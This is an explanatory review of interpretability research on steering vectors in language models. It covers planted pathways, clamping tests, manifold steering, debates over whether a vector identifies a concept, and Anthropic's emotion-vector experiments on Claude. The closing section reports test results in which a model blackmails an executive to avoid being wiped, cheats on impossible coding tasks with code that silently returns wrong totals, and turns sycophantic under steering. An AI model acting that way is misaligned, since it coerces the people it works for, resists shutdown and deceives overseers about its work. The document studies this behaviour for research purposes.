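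Liu and Chen used two tasks, choosing "is" or "are" to match a noun and choosing "he" or "she". They ran every intervention with the planted units on and then off. If the intended answer appeared only with the units on, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. They tested swaps of whole states, directions trained with DAS, and mean-difference vectors at up to five times the difference between the classes.

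Researchers planted four kinds of pathway. One consisted of new silent units, and the other three sent the signal through one, 64 or 128 existing neurons. In the 128-neuron pathway, they kept each neuron within its natural range, so only the combination of values was unnatural.

#### Why distance from natural states fails

An obvious check is to measure how far the altered state lies from natural states at the injection site. For "he" or "she", this distance was worse than chance at distinguishing successes through a planted pathway from genuine successes in every model, with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, because the planted-pathway successes were closer to natural states.

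Liu and Chen suggest that a small, typical-looking push can change the decision through a planted pathway, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. This may partly reflect their design, since the planted units began to fire at most 0.8 standard deviations above the natural maximum. A more basic weakness of distance is that it also counts changes in directions that later layers ignore. In a small synthetic network, distance measures set to catch 90% of harmful changes also flagged at least 93% of harmless ones.

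#### Clamping later neurons to their natural range

Their alternative looks at what happens after the injection. For each neuron in the later feed-forward blocks, they recorded its range on natural prompts that led to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeated the intervention and clamped every neuron to its range, one layer at a time. If $D$ is the logit difference between the two answers after the intervention and $D_{\text{clamped}}$ is its value with clamping, the score is

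$$\frac{\max\left(0,\; \mathrm{sign}(D)\,(D - D_{\text{clamped}})\right)}{\text{median natural } |D|}$$

Suppose an intervention gives a logit difference of 5, clamping reduces it to 0.5, and the median logit difference without intervention is 4. The score is $(5 - 0.5)/4 = 1.125$, so the part of the logit difference that depended on neurons outside their usual range is larger than the typical logit difference without intervention.

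Clamping each neuron separately can miss an unnatural combination. For example, two neurons might each range from 0 to 1 but never both be high on natural text. If steering sets both to 1, clamping leaves them alone, though a later neuron may respond to the pair. A second version of the test therefore first projects each layer's activity onto directions in which nearby natural examples vary. The table gives the range of AUROCs across models and tasks for picking out wrong-mechanism successes from all successes:

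| Test | Individual neurons out of range | Only the combination unnatural |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Adding the state's unnatural part to natural states (Grant and colleagues) | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Clamping later neurons | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Projecting, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The scores in the first column are high partly because clamping a new silent unit sets it to zero, which is almost the operation that defined the correct label. The second column is the real test, and its results are mixed. For example, projection raised the score from 0.65 to 0.83 for verb agreement in Pythia 1.4B, but no test was reliable for pronouns in Qwen.

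#### Trained directions and overshooting

When DAS trained a direction in a model with planted pathways, it often found those pathways. On the pronoun task, excluding the kind of pathway that keeps every neuron in range, 81–100% of its successes came mostly through the planted pathways. Many steering vectors also come from gradient descent, and the usual training objective does not reward the ordinary mechanism over another that gives the same answer.

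Steering at high strength can activate a hidden pathway even if the direction was trained before the pathway was added. Liu and Chen also trained directions in the unmodified models, added the pathways afterwards, and scaled the swaps by up to four times. For pronouns, 31–77% of the successes then came mostly through the same three kinds of pathway, compared with 2–24% for verb agreement.

In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers during training largely solved the first problem. The share of successful pronoun swaps that worked mostly through the planted pathways fell from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty failed when training was barred from using the directions the model normally uses. Fewer swaps succeeded, and at least 92% of those that did still worked mostly through a planted pathway.

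### What the same test finds in unmodified models

Experiments with planted pathways show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does. Liu and Chen therefore applied the clamping test to the four models without planted units, and in three of them added the task of choosing between two names. Only here do they report separate results for mean-difference vectors, which are the closest to ordinary steering. In nine of eleven combinations of model and task, no successful mean-difference intervention scored above 1. In the other two, both on pronouns in Pythia, 0.1% and 0.2% of successful interventions did. Whole-state swaps never scored above 1, and ordinary DAS did so in at most 0.8% of successes.

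The main exception was Qwen2.5 7B, when Liu and Chen barred DAS from its usual direction and from the directions in which natural states varied most. With one or four of those directions excluded, about 30% of the successes on verb agreement scored above 1 (49 of 154 and 47 of 155), as did 12–14% on pronouns. All of these cases came from edits at the last token after layer 20, where ordinary DAS scored above 1 in only 2 of 808 successes and mean-difference vectors never did. With 32 directions excluded, 2 of 55 successes on verb agreement and all 3 on pronouns scored above 1. The neurons involved were ones the model normally uses, but driven outside their range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates, because nobody planted a pathway there and clamping can exaggerate a dependence if later layers react to the clamping. Under the same restriction in Pythia 6.9B, with one direction excluded,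 none of 2,232 successes scored above 1.

The low rates suggest that steering seldom works by pushing individual neurons out of their normal range, but they rule out little else. In models with planted pathways, a score above 1 caught 80–94% of the successes that used the wrong mechanism when individual neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of their activations was unnatural. The test also covers only feed-forward neurons at the last position, so it would miss a pathway through attention or another token. In the two largest models, it covered only every second feed-forward block.

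The interventions were also simpler than most steering. Each edit changed one token position and the outcome was a choice between two words, whereas a formality vector usually acts on hundreds of tokens. The result is good evidence that adding a mean difference doesn't routinely force neurons out of range on simple grammatical choices, but little evidence about whether a strong vector for honesty or formality does so over a whole reply.

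### Following the curve of natural states

One can also try to avoid unnatural states rather than check for them afterwards. Steering in a straight line is a poor choice when the natural states lie on a curve, as they do for the days of the week. If the seven days are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, far from every day. Steering along the arc keeps the midpoint on the circle, between Tuesday and Wednesday.

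Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two routes in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the hidden states after layer 28 for each correct answer. They then reduced the averages to 64 dimensions and fitted a smooth curve through them. If $s(u)$ is the point on the curve at position $u$, the routes from answer $a$ to answer $b$ are

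$$\text{straight: } (1-t)\,h_a + t\,h_b \qquad\qquad \text{curved: } s\left((1-t)\,u_a + t\,u_b\right)$$

with $t$ running from 0 to 1. The straight route is the same as adding $tv$ to $h_a$, where $v = h_b - h_a$ is the difference in means. At 50 points along each route, they replaced the state at the last token with the point on the route and let the remaining layers run.

Along the curve, the probability moved through the days in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle, words unrelated to the task sometimes became more probable than any single answer. They also measured how far the outputs strayed from those the model gives without intervention:

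| Task | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On average, the outputs strayed 2.8 times less when steering followed the curve. Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for hidden states that would make the outputs change in the natural order. The states they found followed the curve more closely than the straight line did, with an $R^2$ of 0.77 against 0.42 for days and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. The search didn't use the curve, but it was limited to the first 32 of the 64 dimensions.

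This is good evidence that the positions along the curve matter to the output, but weaker evidence against ordinary steering. Both routes begin and end at the same averages, so the comparison tests only the points in between, and adding the full mean difference may bring the model close to a natural state. The two methods also replaced different parts of the hidden state, so the path may not explain all of the difference in their results. Only four layers remained after layer 28, which left little room for a hidden pathway.

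Natural outputs don't guarantee an ordinary mechanism either, since the planted pathways also produced the expected answers. The method is hard to apply to most steering targets. Days and ages have a known order, and the value appears directly in the model's answer, but it is unclear whether formality would lie on a curve, or on which one. Wurgaft and colleagues leave concepts such as refusal and sycophancy to future work.

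### Evidence that would support natural use

For the formality vector, the researcher should first check how far steering moves $h \cdot v$. If $h \cdot v$ runs from −1 to 3 on unsteered emails, an effect that appears only when steering raises it to 8 is poor evidence that the model ordinarily uses this direction. Effects that appear while $h \cdot v$ stays between −1 and 3 are much better evidence, especially if they reproduce a good part of the difference between the model's own formal and casual replies.

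The next step is to compare the later layers in two pairs of runs over fixed text, steered against unsteered and naturally formal against naturally casual. If the vector uses the ordinary mechanism, many of the same heads and neurons should differ in both comparisons, and their activity under steering should resemble their activity in naturally formal runs. A neuron that fires only under steering, like $n_3$ in the small network, is a reason to suspect a different mechanism. Clamping it then shows whether the effect depends on it. If steering raises formality by 4 points and clamping later neurons to their natural range leaves a gain of 3.5, activity outside that range accounts for little of the effect. If the gain falls to 0.5, most of the effect probably depends on such activity, unless clamping has damaged the reply in some other way.

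If clamping reveals no unusual pathway, that result is stronger evidence when the researcher has shown that the test can detect one. The researcher can check this by planting pathways for formality in copies of the model, including one that keeps every neuron within its normal range, and running the test on them.

Testing whether the unsteered model relies on its own component along $v$ still requires removing that component. Removal can also create an unnatural state, so it needs the same checks. The evidence that the model ordinarily uses this component is strongest when removing it lowers formality, restoring it brings formality back, and both changes pass through the model components that separate formal from casual replies in unsteered runs.

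## Whether a working vector shows how the model represents a concept

Suppose the formality vector passes those tests too, so the model's own component along $v$ does help make its replies formal. The representation claim is the stronger claim that $v$ is how the model encodes formality. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that successful steering can't establish this, because infinitely many vectors pointing in other directions would have the same effect. The paper's core mathematical argument is sound, but the experiments add little to it.

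### The null-space argument

For a small $\alpha$, adding $\alpha v$ changes the logits by about $\alpha\,vJ$, where $J$ is the Jacobian. Suppose there is a direction $w$ with $wJ = 0$. Then for any number $\beta$,

$$(v + \beta w)J = vJ + \beta\,wJ = vJ$$

so $v + \beta w$ has the same first-order effect as $v$. As long as $v$ has some effect, $w$ can't be a multiple of it, and each value of $\beta$ gives a vector with a different direction. The directions with $wJ = 0$ make up the null space of $J$. If $J$ has rank $r$ and the hidden state has $d$ coordinates, the null space has $d - r$ dimensions, so the proof needs only $r < d$.

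Suppose the formality of a reply depends only on the first of two coordinates. Adding $(1, 5)$ or $(1, -3)$ then raises formality equally, although the cosine between the two vectors is −0.87. Many steering vectors work here, but later layers use only one direction. Finding many working vectors therefore doesn't mean that the model encodes formality in many ways.

#### How large the null space is

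In Llama 3.1 8B, $J$ has 4,096 rows and 128,256 columns, so its rank could be 4,096 and its shape doesn't guarantee a null space. The final normalisation does give $J$ one null direction for each prompt, because it removes any small change along the final hidden state (apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the normalisation's denominator).

Exact null directions seem to be rare. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the Jacobian of every layer of this model on 1,000 texts. A layer's condition number, the most it stretches any direction divided by the least, was about 100 to 1,000 in the middle layers and up to a million in the late ones. Since these numbers are finite, no layer completely erases a direction.

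However, changes along many directions have only a small effect on the output. For a change made at the first layer, the effective rank at the output was only about 7. Effective rank measures how many directions dominate, so the remaining directions can still have some effect. For example, a matrix that stretches one direction by 10 and 99 others by 1 has an effective rank of about 20 but no null space. In practice, $wJ$ is small but not zero for many directions $w$, so a large enough $\beta$ will make $v + \beta w$ behave differently from $v$.

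#### Whether prompts share a null space

Venkatesh and Kurapath define two vectors as equivalent if they give the same output for every prompt and every strength. Their proof covers only small strengths, and they leave larger ones to future work. The proof also takes a vector $w$ from the null space of the Jacobian $J$ at one prompt and applies it to all prompts, although $J$ changes with the prompt. If the null space for one prompt contains only changes to the second coordinate, and the null space for another contains only changes to the third, no nonzero vector is in both.

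They address this in an appendix by assuming that the prompts share a null space fixed by the model's weights. Without that assumption, a few dozen prompts could remove the ambiguity. They estimate that about 59 directions matter in the middle of Llama. If an unrelated set of 59 mattered for each prompt, 70 prompts would cover all 4,096 dimensions.

Real models probably lie between these extremes. Shafran and Geva found that the sensitive directions changed with the context. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared Jacobians on text such as news, code and mathematics in four open models. The singular values of the average Jacobian, which measure how strongly it stretches its main directions, differed greatly from those of the individual Jacobians. This suggests that the directions vary between prompts, though it doesn't measure how much of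 their null space the individual Jacobians share.

#### What the researcher can observe

The proof also leaves out some of the evidence a researcher has. Venkatesh and Kurapath call two vectors equivalent if someone who can read and change the hidden states at one layer would observe the same things with either vector. But their formula compares only the outputs. The researcher can also see that $h + \alpha v$ and $h + \alpha(v + w)$ are different states, and can check which looks more like the model's natural states on formal text. The theorem shows that outputs alone don't identify $v$, but it leaves open whether a researcher with access to the hidden states could identify it.

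### Adding a random direction

To test the argument, Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B towards five traits, using mean-difference vectors from 50 pairs of prompts. They then added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to each $v$ and compared the trait scores with and without it on 100 new prompts. With ten random vectors per trait, the scores differed by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations (Cohen's $d$). They treated anything below 0.2 as negligible.

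How far this added unit vector turns $v$ depends on the length of $v$, which they don't report. The turn is only 11 degrees if $v$ has length 5, but 45 degrees if it has length 1. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) warns that the raw lengths of mean differences vary unpredictably.

A unit vector is probably small relative to the hidden state as well. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) gives a typical hidden-state length of about 50 at layer 10 in unquantised models, and its steering strengths imply about 14 in its Llama model. A vector of length 1 would be 2–7% of those lengths. The layers differ from those in the test, so this is only a rough guide.

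Adding a random vector $w$ to $v$ is a weak test of whether another direction could replace $v$, even if $w$ is made longer, because $v + w$ still contains all of $v$. Random directions seldom make text much more formal, so the scores should stay similar even if only $v$ could do so. Similar scores show only that $w$ has little effect on the trait.

When Venkatesh and Kurapath tried 50 random directions per trait, the average Cohen's $d$ also exceeded the paper's own limit of 0.2 in three of the ten combinations of model and trait. In a test of different kinds of prompt, it reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The paper attributes this to noisy classifiers, but $d$ divides the difference in means by the standard deviation, so noisier scores alone should make it smaller.

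### Estimating the null space from 200 prompts

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space from the covariance of hidden states on 200 prompts. They counted directions with singular values above 0.01 as active and the rest as null. This left 57–63 active directions out of 4,096 in Llama and 116–139 out of 2,048 in Qwen.

For any model, a covariance matrix computed from 200 prompts has rank at most 199, so the method must classify at least 95% of Llama's dimensions and 90% of Qwen's as null. The published fractions, about 94% and 86–88%, are below these minimums. They match the counts only if the divisor is 1,000 instead of the model's width. Dividing by the width gives about 98.5% for Llama and 93–94% for Qwen.

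More importantly, the covariance describes how hidden states vary between prompts, while the Jacobian describes how the output responds to a change in the hidden state. In the earlier linear network that turns $x$ into $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, the second coordinate is always 0, so the covariance method would count it as null, but raising it by 1 changes the output by 2. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that the two spaces are the same.

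### The logit ratio without a null space

Another test measured the logits directly. Let $z_v$ be the logits with $v$ added, $w$ a vector perpendicular to $v$, and $u$ a random vector, all three of the same length. The test computes

$$R = \frac{\lVert z_v - z_{v+w} \rVert}{\lVert z_v - z_u \rVert}$$

Venkatesh and Kurapath found ratios $R$ of 0.47 to 0.73 and concluded that perpendicular directions disturb the output less than random ones. But a random direction is itself almost perpendicular to $v$. The ratio is below 1 because the numerator adds $w$ to $v$, a step of length $\lVert v \rVert$, while the denominator replaces $v$ with $u$, a step of length $\sqrt{2}\,\lVert v \rVert$. If the logits responded equally to every direction, there would be no null space, and $R$ would still be $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71.

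The ratio is lower if $v$ moves the logits more than a random vector does. Let $b$ be the shift from adding $v$ to the unsteered state, and $p$ the further shift from adding $w$. If $u$ moves the logits as far as $w$ does, in a direction unrelated to the shift from $v$, the expected ratio is $p/\sqrt{b^2 + p^2}$. This can be calculated from the published distances:

| Model | Trait | $b$ | $p$ | Expected $R$ | Reported $R$ |
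|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| | Sentiment | 67.6 | 62.8 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| | Truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| | Politeness | 53.1 | 53.0 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| | Agreeableness | 75.7 | 64.6 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Formality | 119.1 | 64.4 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| | Sentiment | 87.7 | 61.8 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| | Truthfulness | 206.0 | 121.3 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
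| | Politeness | 116.9 | 98.7 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| | Agreeableness | 120.0 | 85.0 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The expected ratios, which are calculated without assuming a null space, are close to the reported ones. The distances are evidence against equivalence. If $w$ were in the null space, $p$ would be close to zero, but $w$ moved the logits 54–84% as far as $v$ did in Llama and 85–105% as far in Qwen. The lowest ratios come from Llama, where $v$ had a larger effect than a perpendicular vector of the same length. Those ratios are evidence that $v$ is unusual.

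### Two vectors with a cosine of −0.54

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared each mean-difference vector with the first principal component, the direction in which the hidden states varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet the resulting scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. They call this the most striking case of different vectors having equivalent effects.

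Vectors with a negative cosine can be equivalent, as $(1, 5)$ and $(1, -3)$ were, but here equivalence would require a coincidence. If the principal component and the sentiment vector $v$ have the same length, the principal component is $-0.54$ times $v$ plus 0.84 times a perpendicular vector of that length. In the linear approximation, the first part lowers sentiment. For the sum to raise sentiment as much as $v$ does, the perpendicular vector would have to raise it about 1.8 times as strongly as $v$.

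A simpler explanation is that neither vector changed sentiment much. The comparison has no unsteered condition, so two vectors that did nothing would also count as equivalent. In the logit test, the sentiment vector changed Llama's logits by a root mean square of only about 0.24, though the logits of sentiment words may have changed more.

The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so the same calculation could have returned its negative, with a cosine of +0.54. A better test would steer with both vectors, using both signs of each, and compare the results with those from the unsteered model. If the vectors are equivalent, each should clearly raise sentiment and its negative should lower it.

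### Vectors forced to be orthogonal

A more demanding test is to look for a working vector that has no component along the original. Sinii and colleagues did this with their maths vectors at layers 14 and 15, which had raised accuracy from 14% to about 40%. At each layer they trained a second vector perpendicular to the original and a third perpendicular to both. Each new vector gave lower accuracy than the one before, so the original was not interchangeable with the others that training found.

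This doesn't refute the null-space argument, because $v + w$ is usually not perpendicular to $v$. Write $v = r + n$, where $n$ is the part in the null space and $r$ is the part perpendicular to it. Every equivalent vector has the form $r + n'$, with $n'$ also in the null space. It is perpendicular to $v$ only if

$$n \cdot n' = -\lVert r \rVert^2$$

This is impossible if $v$ has no null part. If $r$ has length 3 and $n$ has length 1, $n'$ must have a length of at least 9, which makes the new vector at least three times as long as $v$.

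Sinii and colleagues contrast their result with that of Jacob and Turner, who in 2024 reported more than 800 orthogonal vectors that made a small Qwen model write code. Jacob and Turner trained each vector, with no limit on its length, to reproduce the original vector's effect on hidden states eight layers later. The original had length 7, and the orthogonal ones grew to about 20. The ones they shortened to 7 no longer made the model write code. This fits the geometry above, although such long vectors might also have worked by producing unnatural hidden states.

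In principle, all 800 vectors could work through a single direction that later layers use, so they also don't imply 800 representations of code. The squared cosines between a set of orthogonal vectors and any one direction add up to at most 1, so 800 vectors can all have a cosine of up to 0.035 with the same direction. With that cosine, adding a vector of length 20 moves the hidden state by 0.7 along the direction, as much as adding a vector of length 7 with a cosine of 0.1.

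Orthogonal vectors can interact later in the network. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing one refusal direction changed the cosine between later hidden states and a second, orthogonal direction. It therefore proposes a stricter test of independence than orthogonality, in which removing either direction must leave the other's cosine with the hidden states unchanged. Different vectors can also work through largely the same mechanism, as Cheng and colleagues found when they traced refusal vectors.

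### Constraints that could single out a direction

A change in output still doesn't, by itself, identify $v$ as the model's encoding of formality. Choosing one direction requires further assumptions or measurements.

One option is to choose the shortest vector with a given effect. It has no component in the null space, and for a single formality score it points along the gradient. It is therefore unique for each prompt, but it can differ between prompts. Averaging over prompts can hide effects that cancel, as in the earlier example of the product $h_1 h_2$. Ostrow and colleagues measure this cancellation with context coherence, the length of the average response divided by the average length of the responses. It is 0 when the responses cancel completely and 1 when the response is the same for every prompt.

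Which vector is shortest also depends on the coordinates. In an appendix, Venkatesh and Kurapath show that one can multiply the hidden states by an invertible matrix and undo this in the next layer's weights, which changes the angles between vectors but not the output. Their derivation leaves out normalisation. RMSNorm divides each hidden state by its length, so in models that use it, the matrix can generally only rotate, reflect or uniformly rescale the states, all of which preserve angles.

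Another approach uses pairs of examples that differ only in formality. The mean difference over these pairs is a single vector, with no free choice of $w$. However, *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) shows that a method that recovers concepts only up to linear mixing can return vectors that each change more than one concept. For example, if the true directions for formality and length are $a$ and $b$, the method might return $a + b$ and $a - b$. Separating $a$ from $b$ requires further information, such as pairs that differ in only one concept at a time.

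*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on differences between matched positive and negative examples to find components, then interprets each component by steering with it. Steering would not reveal an added null direction.

Park and colleagues require independent concepts to have perpendicular directions under a suitable inner product. But *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) points out that the directions of three independent concepts can't all be perpendicular in two dimensions. If a model has more concepts than dimensions, steering one concept must affect others.

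Interchange interventions are more useful here than adding a fixed vector, because they use $v$ to read the source state as well as to change the base state. Suppose only the first coordinate affects formality, and the source exceeds the base by 4 in that coordinate and by 0 in the second. Swapping along $(1, 0)$ transfers the whole difference in the first coordinate, while swapping along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ transfers only 2, and this smaller effect on the output is evidence of the null component. If the second coordinate always rose and fell with the first, both swaps would transfer 4, and we would need prompts on which the coordinates vary separately to distinguish the vectors.

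## Steering as evidence about Claude: emotions and awareness of being tested

Anthropic has used steering to study consequential behaviour in its own commercial models. One study added emotion vectors to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and measured how often it resorted to blackmail or cheated on coding tasks. Another suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test to see whether its good behaviour depended on them. Both studies support the claim that steering with these vectors affects behaviour. It is harder to tell whether the model ordinarily uses the vectors, and whether they represent what their names suggest.

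### From stories to 171 emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, started with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "brooding" and "desperate". They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories for each word on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 stories in total. They asked it to convey the emotion through behaviour, dialogue and circumstances, without using the word or a direct synonym. They then averaged the hidden states in each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. The vector for an emotion is the mean over its stories minus the mean across emotions.

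The vectors still responded to some things that had nothing to do with emotion. To reduce this, Sofroniew and colleagues ran the model on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the directions in which its hidden states varied most, taking enough of them to cover half of the variance. They then removed these directions from every emotion vector. With vectors written as columns, and these directions as the columns of $U$, the cleaned vector is

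$$v' = v - UU^\top v$$

The main results also held without this step. Most of the analyses use a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network, and all steering strengths are fractions of the average length of the hidden state.

The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one message, a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. Changing only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 mg, raised the activation of the "terrified" vector in the later layers.

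None of this is evidence that Claude feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on human emotions, and they state that these do not imply subjective experience.

### Preferences between activities

The first behavioural test measured which activities the model says it prefers. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities and asked about every pair in both orders, for 4,032 questions in total. Using both orders keeps a bias towards the letter A or B from looking like a preference for an activity. They compared the logits of the two letters and converted the results into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. A lead of 200 points usually means winning about three times in four. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping somebody defraud elderly people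 583.

They then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured the emotion vectors' activation on the words describing the activity. Across the 64 activities, activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo score at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74. These results are correlational, so they don't show whether the model uses either direction when it chooses.

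For the steering test, Sofroniew and colleagues divided the activities into two groups of 32. They added a vector to the words describing the activities in one group, at strength 0.5 across a range of middle layers, and left the other group alone. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. They repeated this with 35 emotion vectors, and the effect of steering with a vector correlated at 0.85 with how closely its activation had tracked preference in the unsteered model.

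This is good evidence for an effect claim. The vectors were applied at the same relative strength and in the same positions, yet some raised the scores and others lowered them, so a general disturbance can't explain the results. The tendency of some attention heads to attend to an altered token, as in the concept-injection experiments, can't explain them either, because it should favour the steered option whatever the emotion.

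However, the 35 vectors are not independent evidence. Vectors tended to track preference more closely when a language model rated their emotion as more pleasant (a correlation of 0.76). A single direction for pleasantness, shared by all the vectors, could therefore produce much of the 0.85. To test whether the particular emotion matters, researchers could remove that direction from every vector and steer with what remains.

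Sofroniew and colleagues steered only the words describing an activity, so the vector could affect the answer only through attention. The correlation between activation and preference was much the same at every layer, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. The researchers suggest that attention heads in those layers may read the emotional tone of each option. Steering in late layers could have had a weak effect because few layers remained after the injection, but that doesn't explain the weak effect in early layers. Patching individual heads would test the researchers' suggestion directly.

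#### How strong the push was

The evidence for the natural-use claim is weaker, because a strength of 0.5 is far outside the range that the activities themselves produce. In the paper's list, the activation of "blissful" ranges only from −0.019 to 0.038. If these figures are cosine similarities, like other activations of this size in the paper, steering moved the hidden state along the vector by nearly nine times the width of that range. The total shift may have been even larger, because additions at successive layers accumulate in the residual stream.

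If steering at strength 0.5 adds 212 points and the effect is proportional to strength, the natural range of 0.057 accounts for about 24 points, while the activities' actual scores differ by up to 2,364. The 212 points are therefore weak evidence that the model relies on this direction. It may still do so, because the effect could well be steeper at small strengths.

Steering at a strength of 0.5 also begins to impair the model's comprehension of the text. Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to describe helping somebody defraud elderly people while they steered the words for that activity with the "blissful" vector. At 0.1 the model refused, and at 0.3 it called the fraud "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5 it wrote about spreading happiness and didn't mention fraud. Some of the gain in Elo may therefore come from the model failing to recognise the option rather than preferring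 it more.

The pattern was nearly the same in the base model, which has not yet been trained to be an assistant. With the same vectors, the correlation between how well a vector tracked the model's preferences and how much steering with it changed them was 0.87. Most of the mechanism therefore probably comes from learning to predict human text.

### Blackmail and impossible coding tasks

In the blackmail test, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the emails that the company will wipe it in seven minutes, that only the chief technology officer, Kyle, can prevent this, and that Kyle is hiding an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the finished model recognises the scenario as a test so readily that it never blackmails anyone.

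The coding test consists of seven tasks with requirements that no program can meet without cheating. In one, the model must sum a list of 100,000 numbers in less than 0.0001 seconds. It can either report that this is impossible or cheat. Most of the test lists were evenly spaced, and in one steered run the model exploited this. Its program checked ten entries of each list for even spacing, then applied a formula that would silently give the wrong total for many other lists.

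These are the rates for the blackmail scenario and coding task that the paper describes in most detail:

| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the summing task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| "Desperate" added, 0.05 | 72% | 100% |
| "Desperate" subtracted, 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" added, 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" subtracted, 0.05 | 66% | 100% |

*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, gives 22% as the rate across a suite of scenarios, but the paper reports that rate for this scenario. Across all seven coding tasks, cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as steering with "desperate" increased from −0.1 to +0.1. Cheating fell from about 65% to about 10% when "calm" was increased over the same range.

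These strengths are much more realistic than 0.5. On the paper's prompts about an assistant's situation, the largest average cosine similarity for any of the 171 vectors was 0.05, for "empathetic". Steering at 0.05 is therefore about as strong as a strong natural activation. However, steering stays on throughout the test, while natural activations come and go.

#### Controls and anomalies

The paper's text describes no random-vector control, but several of its other results partly serve the same purpose. Reversing the sign of the "desperate" or "calm" vector reversed its effect, and vectors for other emotions had different effects at similar strengths. Sofroniew and colleagues also made "deflection" vectors from dialogues in which a speaker hides an emotion, and these changed the blackmail rate little or not at all. An arbitrary vector seems unlikely to raise that rate from 22% to 72% in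 one direction and cut it to zero in the other. But steering with "calm" is partly the same test as steering with "desperate" in reverse, since the logit lens shows that the "calm" vector lowers the logit of the word "desperate".

The increases in blackmail are also more convincing than the decreases. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the rate seems easy to lower, perhaps because blackmail requires a plan and anything that disrupts planning may prevent it. With "angry", the rate peaked at a strength of about 0.025 and then fell, apparently because stronger anger steering kept the model from using its leverage. At 0.1, the model exposed the affair to the whole company instead of threatening to.

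That response did not count as blackmail, and neither did the similar emails that often resulted from subtracting "calm" at 0.1. The blackmail rate can therefore fall while the model behaves just as badly, and the curves would be more informative if they included every harmful action. Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail, and in those transcripts the model showed few moral reservations.

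On a separate set of prompts, adding the "calm" vector made the model more sycophantic, as did adding "happy" or "loving". Subtracting these vectors made it harsher. With "loving" added at a strength of 0.1, the model told a user who believed their paintings predicted disasters that their art "connects past, present and future in ways beyond understanding".

### Does desperation ordinarily drive the behaviour?

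Without steering, "desperate" activation rises and falls roughly when the natural-use claim predicts. In one coding transcript, it rose with each failed attempt and fell once the cheating solution had passed the tests. Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote six versions of the blackmail prompt and ran each 50 times. Versions that led to more blackmail had higher "desperate" and lower "calm" activation before the model began its answer. That comparison has only six data points, and a more threatening prompt could raise both "desperate" activation and the blackmail rate without one causing the other.

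Subtracting the vector comes closer to testing whether the model's own desperation is necessary, but it lowers the "desperate" component of every hidden state by a fixed amount, even in states with no desperation to remove. This can leave the model with less of the component than it would ever have by itself. A better experiment would use the six prompts and swap the component between the version with the most blackmail and the version with the least. If the two blackmail rates moved closer together, and by more than after random swaps of equal size, that would be strong evidence that ordinary differences in this component affect how often the model blackmails.

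It is also unclear how steering affects blackmail. Sofroniew and colleagues steered throughout the test, apparently including the emails. In an unsteered run, the "desperate" vector was already active on Kyle's plea to keep the affair secret. Adding more of it might make Kyle seem easier to threaten or Alex's position seem more hopeless. Steering only the emails, and then only the response, would distinguish between these explanations.

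The vector can also affect the model's behavior by changing what it writes before it acts. In one steered run, the model reasoned that it was about to be "permanently destroyed in minutes", which could push even an unsteered model towards blackmail. Running the unsteered model on that reasoning would measure how much the text contributes. The coding results suggest that cheating doesn't require openly emotional text. Adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating, and the paper's example shows no visible emotion, whereas subtracting the "calm" vector produced outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT."

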